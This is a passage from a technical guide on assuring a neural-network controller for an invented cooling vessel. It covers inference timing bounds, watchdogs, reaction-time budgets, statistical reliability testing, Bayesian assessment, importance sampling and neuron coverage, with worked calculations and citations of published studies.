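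Researchers often report only average processing times. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which combines neural networks with lookup tables for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, describes speed as critical on aircraft computers. It reports average times of 33.2 and 57.3 microseconds, measured on the workstation that trained the networks. These times are encouragingly short, but they don't show the longest time, and they would differ on an aircraft computer.

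*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) measured how misleading an average run time can be. It ran a small image network on the main processor (CPU) of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a compact NVIDIA computer, while other programs competed for the hardware. The deadline was 100 milliseconds, the same as the cooling network's cycle. Each row below covers 5,000 runs.

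| Load from other programs | Average time | Time that 99% of runs stayed within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| 25% of the CPU | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| 50% of the CPU | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| 75% of the CPU | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| 100% of the CPU | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| CPU, memory, Bluetooth and disk together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, the average processing time was a third of the deadline, yet more than one result in 100 was late. The network's outputs were the same under every load, so an accuracy test would not have detected the late results. The right-hand column does not show the worst case because it leaves out the slowest 1% of runs, which for the cooling network would be 8,640 cycles a day.

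### How delay affects stability

Delay can harm control even if every command meets its deadline. If the temperature is swinging up and down, a late correction may add coolant when the temperature is already falling, which makes the next swing larger. For a swing with a frequency of ω radians per second and a delay of τ seconds:

phase lost = ω × τ

Phase is the position within a swing, and a full swing is 360 degrees. At 2 radians per second, a swing lasts about 3.1 seconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 radians of phase lag, or about 11.5 degrees.

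Engineers compare this loss with the phase margin, which is the additional phase a control loop can lose before its swings stop dying away. If a loop has a margin of 45 degrees at 2 radians per second, a 100-millisecond delay would remove about a quarter of it, and a delay of about 0.39 seconds would make the loop unstable. The vessel's loop must be slower because its valve takes up to 2 seconds to open. At 0.2 radians per second, a 100-millisecond delay removes only 1.1 degrees, but a steady delay of 1.5 seconds removes 17 degrees.

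The formula assumes a constant delay and a controller that responds in proportion to its input. A neural network does not respond in proportion over its whole range, so the developer should treat the result as a first estimate and then simulate the network with realistic delays.

Jitter makes this harder. A developer can include a constant delay in the training simulator, but a variable delay may also corrupt the network's inputs. Suppose the vessel is heating at 5 °C per second, and the software calculates the rate by dividing the temperature change between two readings by 0.1 seconds. If one reading is 65 milliseconds late and the next is on time, the software calculates 8.25 °C per second and then 1.75 °C per second. The second figure could lead the network to open the valve too late. The software can avoid this error by recording the time of each reading and dividing by the actual time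 between readings.

### Why the same calculation takes different times

A fixed network does almost the same amount of arithmetic for every input, although language models are an exception because their answers vary in length. If the cooling network has ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, it performs 10 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,800 multiplications per command, whether the vessel is steady or overheating. The time per command still varies, mainly because of the hardware.

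Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. If another program has displaced the network's weights from the cache, the processor has to fetch them from the much slower main memory. On compact computers such as the Jetson, the CPU and the graphics processor (GPU) share the main memory, so each may have to wait for the other. When several programs use a GPU, its scheduler decides which program's work runs first. *MultiVic* (2025) concludes that GPUs and other modern accelerators are not time-predictable, because of how they execute programs and the interference in shared memory.

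Processors also slow down to limit heat and power. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) ran two networks at once on a Jetson Orin Nano. As power use approached the board's limit of about 20 watts, the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to around half its maximum speed, and the networks missed deadlines. Heat could cause a similar slowdown in a closed control cabinet in summer, and a short test in a cool laboratory could miss it.

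Software also adds delays. *ANIRA* (2025), a study of neural networks for live audio, tested three inference engines, the programs that run trained networks. All three requested or released memory while computing, which can take an unpredictable time. LibTorch, the worst of the three, also waited for locks (signals that stop two tasks from using the same data at once), and with one network it opened files during the first run. A developer can avoid delays specific to the first run by running the network several times before connecting it to the valve, but some of these operations recur in every run. A network as small as the vessel's can run without an inference engine if the developer converts it to plain code that reserves all its memory in advance.

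### Four ways to bound the time

| Method | What it provides | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | A time that the code cannot exceed | The analyst has the exact machine code, a limit on every loop and a correct model of the processor and any interference |
| Extreme-value statistics | A time that the code exceeds only with a stated, small probability | The tests represent service conditions, and the longest times follow one stable pattern |
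| Isolation | Protection from delays caused by other programs | The partition covers every shared resource that matters, including memory and power |
| Watchdog | A guarantee that no late result reaches the valve | The timer is independent of the network, and the fallback is safe and still has time to act |

#### Static analysis

A static analysis tool examines the machine code without running it, finds the slowest route through the code, and adds up the longest time each step on that route can take. Suppose the cooling network runs on a simple processor with 100 million clock cycles per second, and each multiplication, including its memory access, takes at most 50 cycles. The 4,800 multiplications then take at most 2.4 milliseconds. Even if other work made the total ten times as long, the network would finish well within its 100-millisecond cycle.

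The same calculation gives 150 seconds for an image network with 300 million multiplications. That bound is useless because most memory accesses are much faster than the worst one. A better bound requires a detailed model of the cache, which manufacturers may not publish. The tool must also account for faster accesses, because on some processors they can change the order of later instructions and make the whole program take longer.

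Specialised hardware can make larger networks easier to analyse. In 2021, Restuccia and Biondi measured how a Xilinx accelerator executes driver-assistance networks, built a model from the results, and used it to derive bounds on response time. These bounds are reliable only if the measurements revealed all the relevant behaviour. They also designed an additional circuit to make the accelerator more predictable. *MultiVic* instead proposes a new multicore processor designed from the start for predictable timing.

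#### Measurement and extreme-value statistics

Many developers take the longest time they have measured and add a margin, such as 20%. This works only if the tests included conditions close to the worst case. In Swami's experiment, 99% of runs on the otherwise idle CPU finished within 18.6 milliseconds. Adding 20% gives 22.3 milliseconds, but the average under combined load was 104 milliseconds.

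Extreme-value statistics replaces the arbitrary margin with a calculation:

1. Run the software many times under representative conditions and record each time.
2. Choose a high threshold and keep only the times above it.
3. Fit a curve to the amounts by which those times exceed the threshold.
4. Extend the curve to the probability that the safety case requires.

The usual curve is:

chance of exceeding the threshold by more than *y* = *q* × (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

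Here *q* is the share of runs above the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how slowly very long times become rarer. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes *q* × e^(−*y*/σ).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs take longer than 50 milliseconds, σ is 3 milliseconds and ξ is zero. The time that one run in a billion would exceed is then about 98 milliseconds, just within the cooling network's cycle. If ξ is 0.1, the answer is about 170 milliseconds. With only 100 times above the threshold, the developer could hardly tell which value of ξ is right. (One run in a billion is also less rare than it sounds, since the cooling network would reach a billion runs in a little over three years.)

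The method requires the times to be independent and to come from one unchanging distribution, and real measurements often don't meet these requirements. The European project SAFEXPLAIN chose NVIDIA's Orin hardware as its platform. According to CORDIS, by March 2024 the project had analysed the hardware and chosen configurations as a basis for real-time guarantees. With funding from the project, Manau, Vilardell and colleagues measured 2,790 randomly generated workloads on the CPU of an AGX Orin in *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*. The workloads combined basic operations that AI software uses, such as matrix multiplication.

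Only 39 of the 2,790 workloads passed the standard statistical tests. Manau and colleagues then checked the longest times in those 39 more closely:

| Result of the closer check | Workloads |
|---|---|
| The longest times followed one pattern | 5 |
| The longest times included a second pattern, with enough data to analyse it separately | 25 |
| There were signs of a second pattern, but too few data to analyse it | 9 |

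A rare second pattern in execution times can appear when, for example, a background task occasionally runs at the same time. In an artificial example where 1% of times came from a slower distribution, one common curve gave a bound more than three times too high, and another gave a bound that was too low, which is the dangerous error. But in one of the real workloads, the correction changed the estimates by less than 1%. The results show that a developer cannot take the method's assumptions for granted on this hardware, but they do not give a failure rate for complete neural networks.

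Small samples make the threshold even harder to choose. *Probabilistic Timing Estimates in Scenarios Under Testing Constraints*, also funded by SAFEXPLAIN, found that a method based on Markov's inequality gave the best balance of reliability and precision when measurements were scarce. In the simplest form of the inequality, the chance of exceeding a given time is at most the average divided by that time. If the average is 20 milliseconds, at most 20% of runs can take longer than 100 milliseconds. This bound needs no threshold, but it is very loose, and tightening it requires more elaborate versions of the inequality. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, propose such a version for cases where very long times are relatively common. None of these methods can account for a load that the tests did not include.

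The US NRC's *Guidance on Digital Computer Real-Time Performance* (2015), a draft revision of its instructions to reviewers, recommends combining analysis with testing. Analysis can more easily cover every case but may predict times that could never occur, while tests measure real times but may miss the worst case.

#### Isolation

Isolation reserves part of the hardware for one program. Martín and colleagues compared three ways of sharing an NVIDIA GPU. Multi-Process Service lets programs run side by side more efficiently but doesn't truly separate them. Multi-Instance GPU physically divides the computing units and the memory. Green Contexts reserve only computing units, so programs still compete for memory.

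On a large A100 GPU, the physical partitions almost eliminated late results for a medium-sized network, though a few appeared for larger networks at high rates. The Jetson Orin Nano does not support physical partitions, and Green Contexts did not prevent missed deadlines there because the whole GPU slowed down. On the more powerful AGX Orin, with the same number of computing units per program, isolation was almost complete. Partitioning can also limit how fast a network runs. On the Orin Nano, one small network's highest reliable rate fell from 134 to 79 runs per second when it had half of the GPU.

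Martín and colleagues counted a rate as reliable after three batches of 1,000 runs without a late result. If runs are independent, this supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 1,000 results would be late. The cooling network could still have up to 864 late results a day within that limit.

Swami reports a more favourable result from similar hardware. A GPU version of the image network still ran in under 11 milliseconds under the combined load that had delayed the CPU version, and running up to four other programs on the GPU did not affect it. Swami notes, though, that the two versions used different software and numerical precision, so isolation may not explain the whole difference. Spare capacity probably helped too, because the network ran only ten times a second, whereas Martín and colleagues deliberately ran theirs as fast as they reliably could. A developer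 who needs predictable timing should therefore leave much of the processor unused.

#### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that starts at the beginning of each cycle. If the network does not finish before the timer runs out, the system discards the network's result and uses a fallback. The developer doesn't need to know why the network was late or how late it could be. The watchdog should run on separate hardware, because an overload that delays the network could also delay a timer on the same processor.

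Discarding late results also prevents a backlog. Suppose each run takes 104 milliseconds, the average under Swami's combined load, and the software works through every reading in order. A new reading arrives every 100 milliseconds, so the delay grows by about 4 milliseconds per run. After an hour, the network would be responding to temperatures from more than two minutes earlier, while still producing commands at an almost normal rate.

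The system needs a separate rule for responding to missed deadlines. The valve could hold its last position for one or two cycles, since the temperature would change by at most 0.5 °C in each, and the conventional temperature controller could take over after three misses in a row. That rule alone would let the network miss two deadlines out of every three indefinitely, so the designer should also limit the total, perhaps to five misses in any 20 cycles. Zheng and colleagues suggest including response-time limits in a formal description of what each learned component assumes and provides, which would give the designers of the watchdog and the network the same figures.

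### The vessel's reaction-time budget

The trip acts at 380 °C and damage occurs at 400 °C. At 5 °C per second, the protection therefore has 20 ÷ 5 = 4.0 seconds. The developer divides this time among the stages between the thermometer and the valve:

| Stage | Longest time | Possible temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.5 s | 2.5 °C |
| Computing | 0.1 s | 0.5 °C |
| Opening the valve | 2.0 s | 10 °C |
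| Total | 2.6 s | 13 °C |
| Left over | 1.4 s | 7 °C |

The NRC recommends that the timing analysis cover the entire loop, including data conversion and communication. The time allotted to sensing must also include the wait between readings, because the temperature may pass 380 °C just after a reading. The valve takes up most of the total time. A faster network would not shorten the total, because the trip does not need the network's output.

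Now suppose the designer saves money by running the trip's monitor on the same processor as the network. The monitor's own calculation still takes 0.1 seconds, but it may have to wait up to 1.5 seconds for the network to finish:

0.5 + 1.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 4.1 seconds

The protection misses its deadline by 0.1 seconds and the vessel reaches 400.5 °C, even though every component has worked correctly. Ordinary operation may not reveal the problem for years, because damage occurs only when a long wait coincides with rapid heating.

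The designer could give the monitor priority, so that it interrupts the network. This removes most of the wait, but the network may still delay the monitor by holding a lock the monitor needs or by competing with it for memory. A separate processor is easier to justify. The NRC's guidance advises designers to avoid multitasking, interrupts and dynamic scheduling (deciding during operation which task runs next), or to explain how they control the risk.

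Computing delays cannot use all of the remaining 1.4 seconds, because a thermometer that reads 3 °C low would take up 0.6 seconds of it.

The network's own delays can also place demands on the trip. If the network stalls for 1.5 seconds ten times a day, it is unavailable for 15 seconds a day, or about 0.017% of the time. The plant records contain 25 episodes of rapid heating in two years, so by chance one would begin during a stall about 0.002 times a year. That is a small part of the allowance of one loss of control a year. But stalls and rapid heating may not be independent. Rapid heating may set off alarms, extra logging and display updates, which load the processor when the network must respond quickly. The developer should therefore measure timing during simulated emergencies with all those functions running.

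### Timing evidence to file

| Evidence | What to record for the cooling vessel | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end budget | The longest time for each stage from thermometer to valve, and the margin left for other errors | Whether the budget includes waiting and communication, and counts each margin only once |
| Timing method and its confidence | The bound or estimated probability, the method's assumptions and the evidence for them | Whether the hardware, clock settings and machine code match those in service |
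| Tests under full load | The distribution of times, the longest time and every late result, with all alarms, logs and communications active | Whether the tests lasted long enough for the equipment to heat up |
| Response to a missed deadline | The watchdog's limits, the action it triggers and the temperature reached in tests with deliberate delays | Whether the watchdog still works when the network's processor is overloaded or stops |

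The NRC wants people who did not design the system to choose the test conditions, including some at the system's maximum load. If the developer tests only a small prototype, its guidance also requires calculating the delays that additional sensors, controllers and communication links will cause in the full system.

Timing evidence is more likely to remain valid after retraining than most other evidence about a network. Retraining does not change the number of multiplications if the network keeps the same structure and number format and the conversion tool produces the same code apart from the weights. The developer has to check the code because some tools remove weights that are zero. A new operating system, graphics driver or inference engine can change the timing even if the weights stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the timing tests after such a change.

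## Testing and what it can prove about failure rates

The vessel's safety argument assumes that the network loses control at most once a year. Training records, explanations and timing measurements cannot establish that rate, so the developer has to run tests and count failures. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a reliability claim is meaningful only if it has a clear definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For the cooling network, a failure could be any episode in which the true temperature reaches 380 °C and the trip has to act.

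### From recorded data to live control

Tests should begin where mistakes cost nothing, and the network should control the real valve only at the end. The developer should also set the condition for each step before seeing any results. For the invented vessel, the plan might be:

| Stage | What the network does | Claim the results support | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Gives commands for recorded readings that nobody used in training | The network learned the task and did not just memorise examples | It meets its requirements in all 27 combinations of conditions |
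| Simulation | Controls a simulated vessel | It keeps control throughout the operating domain, if the simulator is accurate | The failure rate is low enough at the chosen confidence, and the team can explain every failure |
| Real hardware | Runs on its service computer with real sensors and a real valve | Noise, delay and wear do not spoil the result | Peak temperatures are within 1 °C of the simulator's predictions |
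| Shadow running | Receives live readings while the existing controller operates the valve | Conditions at the plant match the tested ones | A full year passes without unfamiliar readings or unexplained disagreements |
| Limited supervised operation | Operates the valve with restricted heating, an active trip and an operator on watch | It rarely loses control in real service | It has run long enough without failure to support the next, wider use |

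Testing on held-out data is quick, but it cannot show how small errors build up when each command changes the next reading. When ordinary software is written to open the valve above 385 °C, testers try 384.9 °C and 385.1 °C, and they can trust its behaviour at other temperatures because they know the code. Adelard warns that this reasoning may not hold for AI, which can fail far from any expected boundary. Test cases for a learned system therefore need to be spread across the whole temperature range.

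**Simulation** lets errors build up as they would in the plant, and it is fast. The plant records contain about 2,000 heating episodes a year. If every loss of control happens in such an episode, one loss a year is one failure in 2,000 episodes. About 6,000 simulated episodes without a failure would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is no higher than that (the calculation is explained below). At ten minutes each, these episodes would take 1,000 hours in real time, or one hour on a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is accurate.

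**Testing on real hardware** addresses that doubt. The team can first connect the real computer, thermometer and valve to a simulated vessel (hardware-in-the-loop testing), then use a physical rig. If the simulator predicts a peak of 376 °C and the rig reaches 379 °C, the team has to correct the simulator and repeat the previous stage, even though the rig stayed below 380 °C.

**Shadow running** shows whether the live readings resemble the test data and whether the network copes with months of continuous service. It cannot show that the network controls the vessel well, because the existing controller keeps the temperature steady whatever the network commands. The developer can learn more by using simulation to study moments when the two disagree. If the existing controller opens the valve to 60% and the network would have opened it to 35%, a simulation can start from that moment and show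 what would have happened with the network's setting.

**Limited supervised operation** provides the first direct evidence of how the network affects the plant. The owner might limit heating to 1 °C per second, so that the vessel would take at least 30 seconds to go from 370 °C to 400 °C and an operator would have some chance to intervene. A good record under this limit supports a claim only about slow heating. The owner can then raise the limit in steps, with a new period of supervision each time.

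If the developer retrains the network at any point, the new version has to start again with held-out data.

### The number of failure-free tests

Suppose that a network has a probability *p* of failing in each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be small for any network that misses the target. For a confidence level *C*, the condition is:

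(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If the owner wants to replace the vessel's conventional trip with a network whose probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) for 95% confidence, which rounds up to 2,995 demands. For 99% confidence, *n* must be at least 4,603.

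For a controller that works continuously, the developer counts time instead. If the controller loses control at a rate of λ per year, its chance of running for *t* years without a loss is e^(−λ*t*), and the loss-free running time required for confidence *C* is −ln(1 − *C*) / λ.

| Claim | Evidence without a failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on at most 1 demand in 100 | 299 demands | 459 demands |
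| Fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 | 2,995 demands | 4,603 demands |
| Fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000 | 29,956 demands | 46,050 demands |
| Loses control at most once a year | 3 years | 4.6 years |
| Loses control at most once in 10 years | 30 years | 46 years |
| Loses control at most once in 1,000 years | 3,000 years | 4,600 years |

As a rule of thumb, to claim a given interval between failures with 95% confidence, a developer needs failure-free testing for three times that interval. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule for all four SILs.

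The safety argument needs a claim of one loss a year, which is feasible to demonstrate. Three vessels with the same frozen network could provide three years of experience in one year. Thirty failure-free years would take ten vessels three years, and few owners have ten vessels. The network that replaced the trip would face about one real demand a year, so 2,995 demands would take about 3,000 years in service. A rig that took ten minutes per demand could run them in about 21 days.

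The network also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 1,000 demands, it has only a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. A network that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74% chance.

The developer can allow one failure and still meet the target, but the same claim at 95% confidence then requires more tests, about 4,740 demands. The developer has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. Otherwise they could keep testing after each failure until the results happened to look good.

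### What the calculation assumes

The formula's simplicity makes it easy to misuse. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from a product's history and claim a SIL, and that this generally fails because the mathematical conditions do not hold. The formula depends on four such conditions.

**The tests are independent.** As with the training data, the developer has to count heating episodes, not single readings. Even episodes can be too similar to count separately. If 2,995 rig runs consist of groups of ten near-copies, they contain only about 300 separate tests and support a claim of one failure in 100. Leftover heat or stored data can also carry over from one run to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers.

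**The test demands must be realistic.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in testing and in service have identical distributions, not just similar ones. They describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software has a perfect record because that combination never occurred in its operating history, but it fails in a new plant where the combination sometimes occurs. A network could have an equivalent weakness that nobody put there on purpose. Suppose 5% of real demands on the vessel's trip involve rapid heating with a worn valve, and a network fails in 10% of those. It fails on one demand in 200 overall, five times the permitted rate, yet it could pass any number of tests with new valves.

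**The check for failures is reliable.** If the test equipment misses half of all failures, 2,995 apparent successes support a claim of no better than one failure in 500. For the vessel, a separate calibrated thermometer can check every run automatically. Adelard notes that most AI applications have no such check, so a person has to review each case, which is impractical on a large scale.

**The system does not change.** This assumption covers everything the system depends on, which developers may not fully know. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, developers assured assessors that their software did not use GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

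### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Two papers from the early 1990s set out the limits of this approach. Both deal with conventional software, but they apply equally to neural networks because they consider only the program's inputs and outputs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and few projects can afford more than ten copies.

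Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement can still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. To reach the aircraft requirement at ten inputs per second, the trend would have to continue through 23 repairs, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

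Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns from testing and repairing a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures and each repair improves reliability less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

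They also asked what an observer with no other knowledge should expect after a time *t₀* without failure. Their answer is:

probability of surviving a further time *t* = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

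Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system has one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing even to the aircraft requirement takes only 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually need longer for each test. The vessel's trip is close to this exception, since it faces about one demand a year and a rig can produce one every ten minutes. Simulated demands take less time, but they test only the network's decisions, so they cannot reveal a sticking valve.

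### Evidence from before the tests

Developers seldom start from complete ignorance, so one response to these limits is to use Bayesian inference, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. But the developer may choose an optimistic prior belief. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this risk because the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and then assumes the worst about everything else.

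In the simplest version, the assessor gives a probability *P* that the software has no faults that could cause a failure. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability *x*. After *k* successful tests, the probability that the next *m* demands will also succeed is at least the lowest value, over every possible *x*, of:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *x*)^(*k*+*m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *x*)^*k*]

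The worst *x* is neither very high nor very low. Software that fails often would not have passed the tests, and software that almost never fails would probably survive the next *m* demands. Suppose that the developer wants to know about a future ten times as long as the tests:

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Guaranteed chance of no failure in the next 10*k* demands |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
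| 50% | 60% |
| 1% | 2% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the top row to argue that well-developed software needs only about a tenth as much testing. They add a method called bootstrapping, in which the first claim covers only a short period with a few copies in service. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing is enough. Experience from that year supports the claim for the next, when more copies are running.

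In the table's top row, the assessor was already 95% sure before the first test, and the tests added about one percentage point. Nobody can currently justify 95% confidence that a neural network has no faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that AI components may therefore not qualify for this method. A good track record doesn't help much either. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, if a developer's last five networks all met their targets, the probability that the next one will is 6/7, or 86%.

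Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much harder caution makes it to meet a reliability target when the prior evidence is weak. Their target was a 99% chance that the software would handle its next 46 demands correctly. They first used a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of values, and assumed the worst case consistent with them.

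| Failures during the tests | Demands needed with the uniform prior | Demands needed with the conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | About 39,000 to 47,000 |
| 1 | 9,229 | About 52,000 to 63,000 |
| 2 | 13,855 | About 76,000 to 86,000 |

The conservative figures vary with the boundaries of the three ranges. Some boundaries make the target impossible to meet after a single failure, however many successes follow. These methods can therefore cut the testing to a tenth or multiply it by ten, depending on what the assessor believes at the start and can defend. The vessel's conventional trip could benefit from prior evidence because engineers can check its design in full, but the network probably could not.

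These results also require the tests to be independent of one another. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the answer.

Salako and Muhammad report an earlier finding that, after a test reveals a failure and the fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the old results and start counting again, as many developers would. Repairing a neural network means retraining it, so the old successes no longer count, but the failure is still a warning about the method that produced both versions.

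### Simulating rare events

Another reply is to make better use of each simulation. An ordinary simulation spends almost all its time on conditions that the network handles easily. In importance sampling, the developer runs the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) × sum, over the failures, of (probability in service / probability in the tests)

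For the vessel, rapid heating with a worn valve might occur in one heating episode in 2,000. Suppose the network loses control in 2% of those episodes and in no others, so its true failure probability is 1 in 100,000 per episode. In 10,000 ordinary simulated episodes, the combination would appear about five times and most likely cause no failures. If the developer instead includes this combination in half of the 10,000 episodes, about 100 episodes would end in failure. Each failure has a weight of (1/2,000) / (1/2) = 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. At 2,000 episodes a year, this is about one loss of control in 50 years.

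The answer is accurate only if the figure of one in 2,000 is accurate. The plant never recorded this combination, so the figure comes from assuming that heating rate and valve wear are unrelated. If the combination were five times as common, the network would lose control five times as often, and no number of simulations would reveal the mistake. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that the classical method needs a known distribution of conditions, which developers of autonomous systems rarely have.

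The same paper shows why developers have to choose the dangerous conditions together. In the plant records, about one heating episode in 160 is rapid. A developer who drew the heating rate at random and then picked the worst valve for it would still see rapid heating in only about one run in 160. *DiffTilt* instead trains a generative model on whole scenarios and steers it towards those with a small safety margin.

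Importance sampling can also go wrong without any visible sign. If the developer samples some region 100 times less often than it occurs in service, a single failure there has a weight of 100. Most sets of runs contain no such failure and give estimates that are too low, while the few that contain one give estimates that are far too high. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) traces slow and unstable results at very small probabilities to sampling distributions that rarely reach extreme values. It mixes in a second distribution that reaches them more often, which gave more accurate estimates in less time on the paper's test problems.

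### Searching for failures

A developer can also look for failures without estimating their rate, a method called falsification. A program runs a simulation, measures how close the temperature came to 380 °C, changes the heating rate, valve response and sensor error to reduce the margin, and repeats the simulation. It may find a failure in a few hundred runs that random testing would miss in a million.

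The search produces a list of failures, not a failure rate. If 30 of 1,000 search runs fail, that does not mean the network has a 3% failure rate, because the program was looking for conditions that cause failures. If the search finds no failures, that is only weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover a limited part of the space in which failures occur. It proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a guaranteed limit on its error for a finite number of samples.

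The vessel's developer can combine the two methods, using a search to find the dangerous combinations and then importance sampling to estimate how much each one adds to the failure rate. These estimates help the developer separate weaknesses that may be tolerable, such as one that occurs once in a million episodes, from those that are not, such as one that occurs in every cold week.

### Neuron coverage

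Testers of conventional software measure coverage, such as the share of program lines that their tests have executed. A line that never ran could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a useful warning. In 2017, a system called DeepXplore introduced a similar measure for neural networks:

neuron coverage = units whose output exceeded a threshold in at least one test / all units

If the tests push 96 of the cooling network's 128 internal units above the threshold, the coverage is 75%. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen later refinements of this measure. Some divide each unit's output into bands, and others use groups of units.

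The comparison with program lines is weak because a line of code usually does one thing, while a unit in a network contributes to many different commands. A unit may contribute to correct commands in steady conditions and still contribute to a late one when the valve is worn. A few varied readings could push all 128 units above the threshold, and the measure would then stay at 100% whatever the developer tested next.

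One of the leading refinements, NLC, avoids thresholds and measures how widely the units' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this variance can fall as a developer adds tests. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC deals with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

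More importantly, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between coverage and finding faults when it tested several coverage measures on language models. The coverage gained from error-causing inputs differed by only 0.32% from the coverage gained from inputs containing harmless noise, so the measures responded mainly to novelty. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests slightly increased the number of error-causing inputs, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. The measures were better at recognising variety. In 26 of 33 configurations they reflected how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 of 33 they reflected how many categories the inputs covered.

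Language models are very different from a small controller, so the exact figures may not carry over. But Zheng and colleagues reach a similar judgement about vehicles and robots, where they consider neural coverage limited evidence that the whole system is safe. Measures based on inputs look more promising. Kim and colleagues describe one, Input Domain Coverage, that correlates strongly with fault detection. The vessel's developer already has a simple measure of this kind in the 27 combinations of heating rate, valve response and coolant pressure. The developer can find missing tests by looking for empty cells in that table, but can't work out what to test from an inactive unit.

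### The dispute over quantifying failure

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC stated in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also hold that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of their safety.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) presents a method for calculating an upper limit, with a confidence level, on the probability that a network misclassifies an input. The method relies on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. The paper also cites a method by Guerriero and colleagues that selects test cases to expose as many errors as possible while keeping the estimated error rate unbiased.

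A calculation based on an operational profile is easy to set up for the vessel. The shares below come from the plant records, and the test results are invented:

| Heating rate | Share of episodes | Failures in simulation | Contribution to losses of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 °C per second | 91.0% | 0 in 100,000 | 0 a year |
| 1 to 2.5 °C per second | 8.4% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.03 a year |
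| Above 2.5 °C per second | 0.6% | 50 in 10,000 | 0.06 a year |

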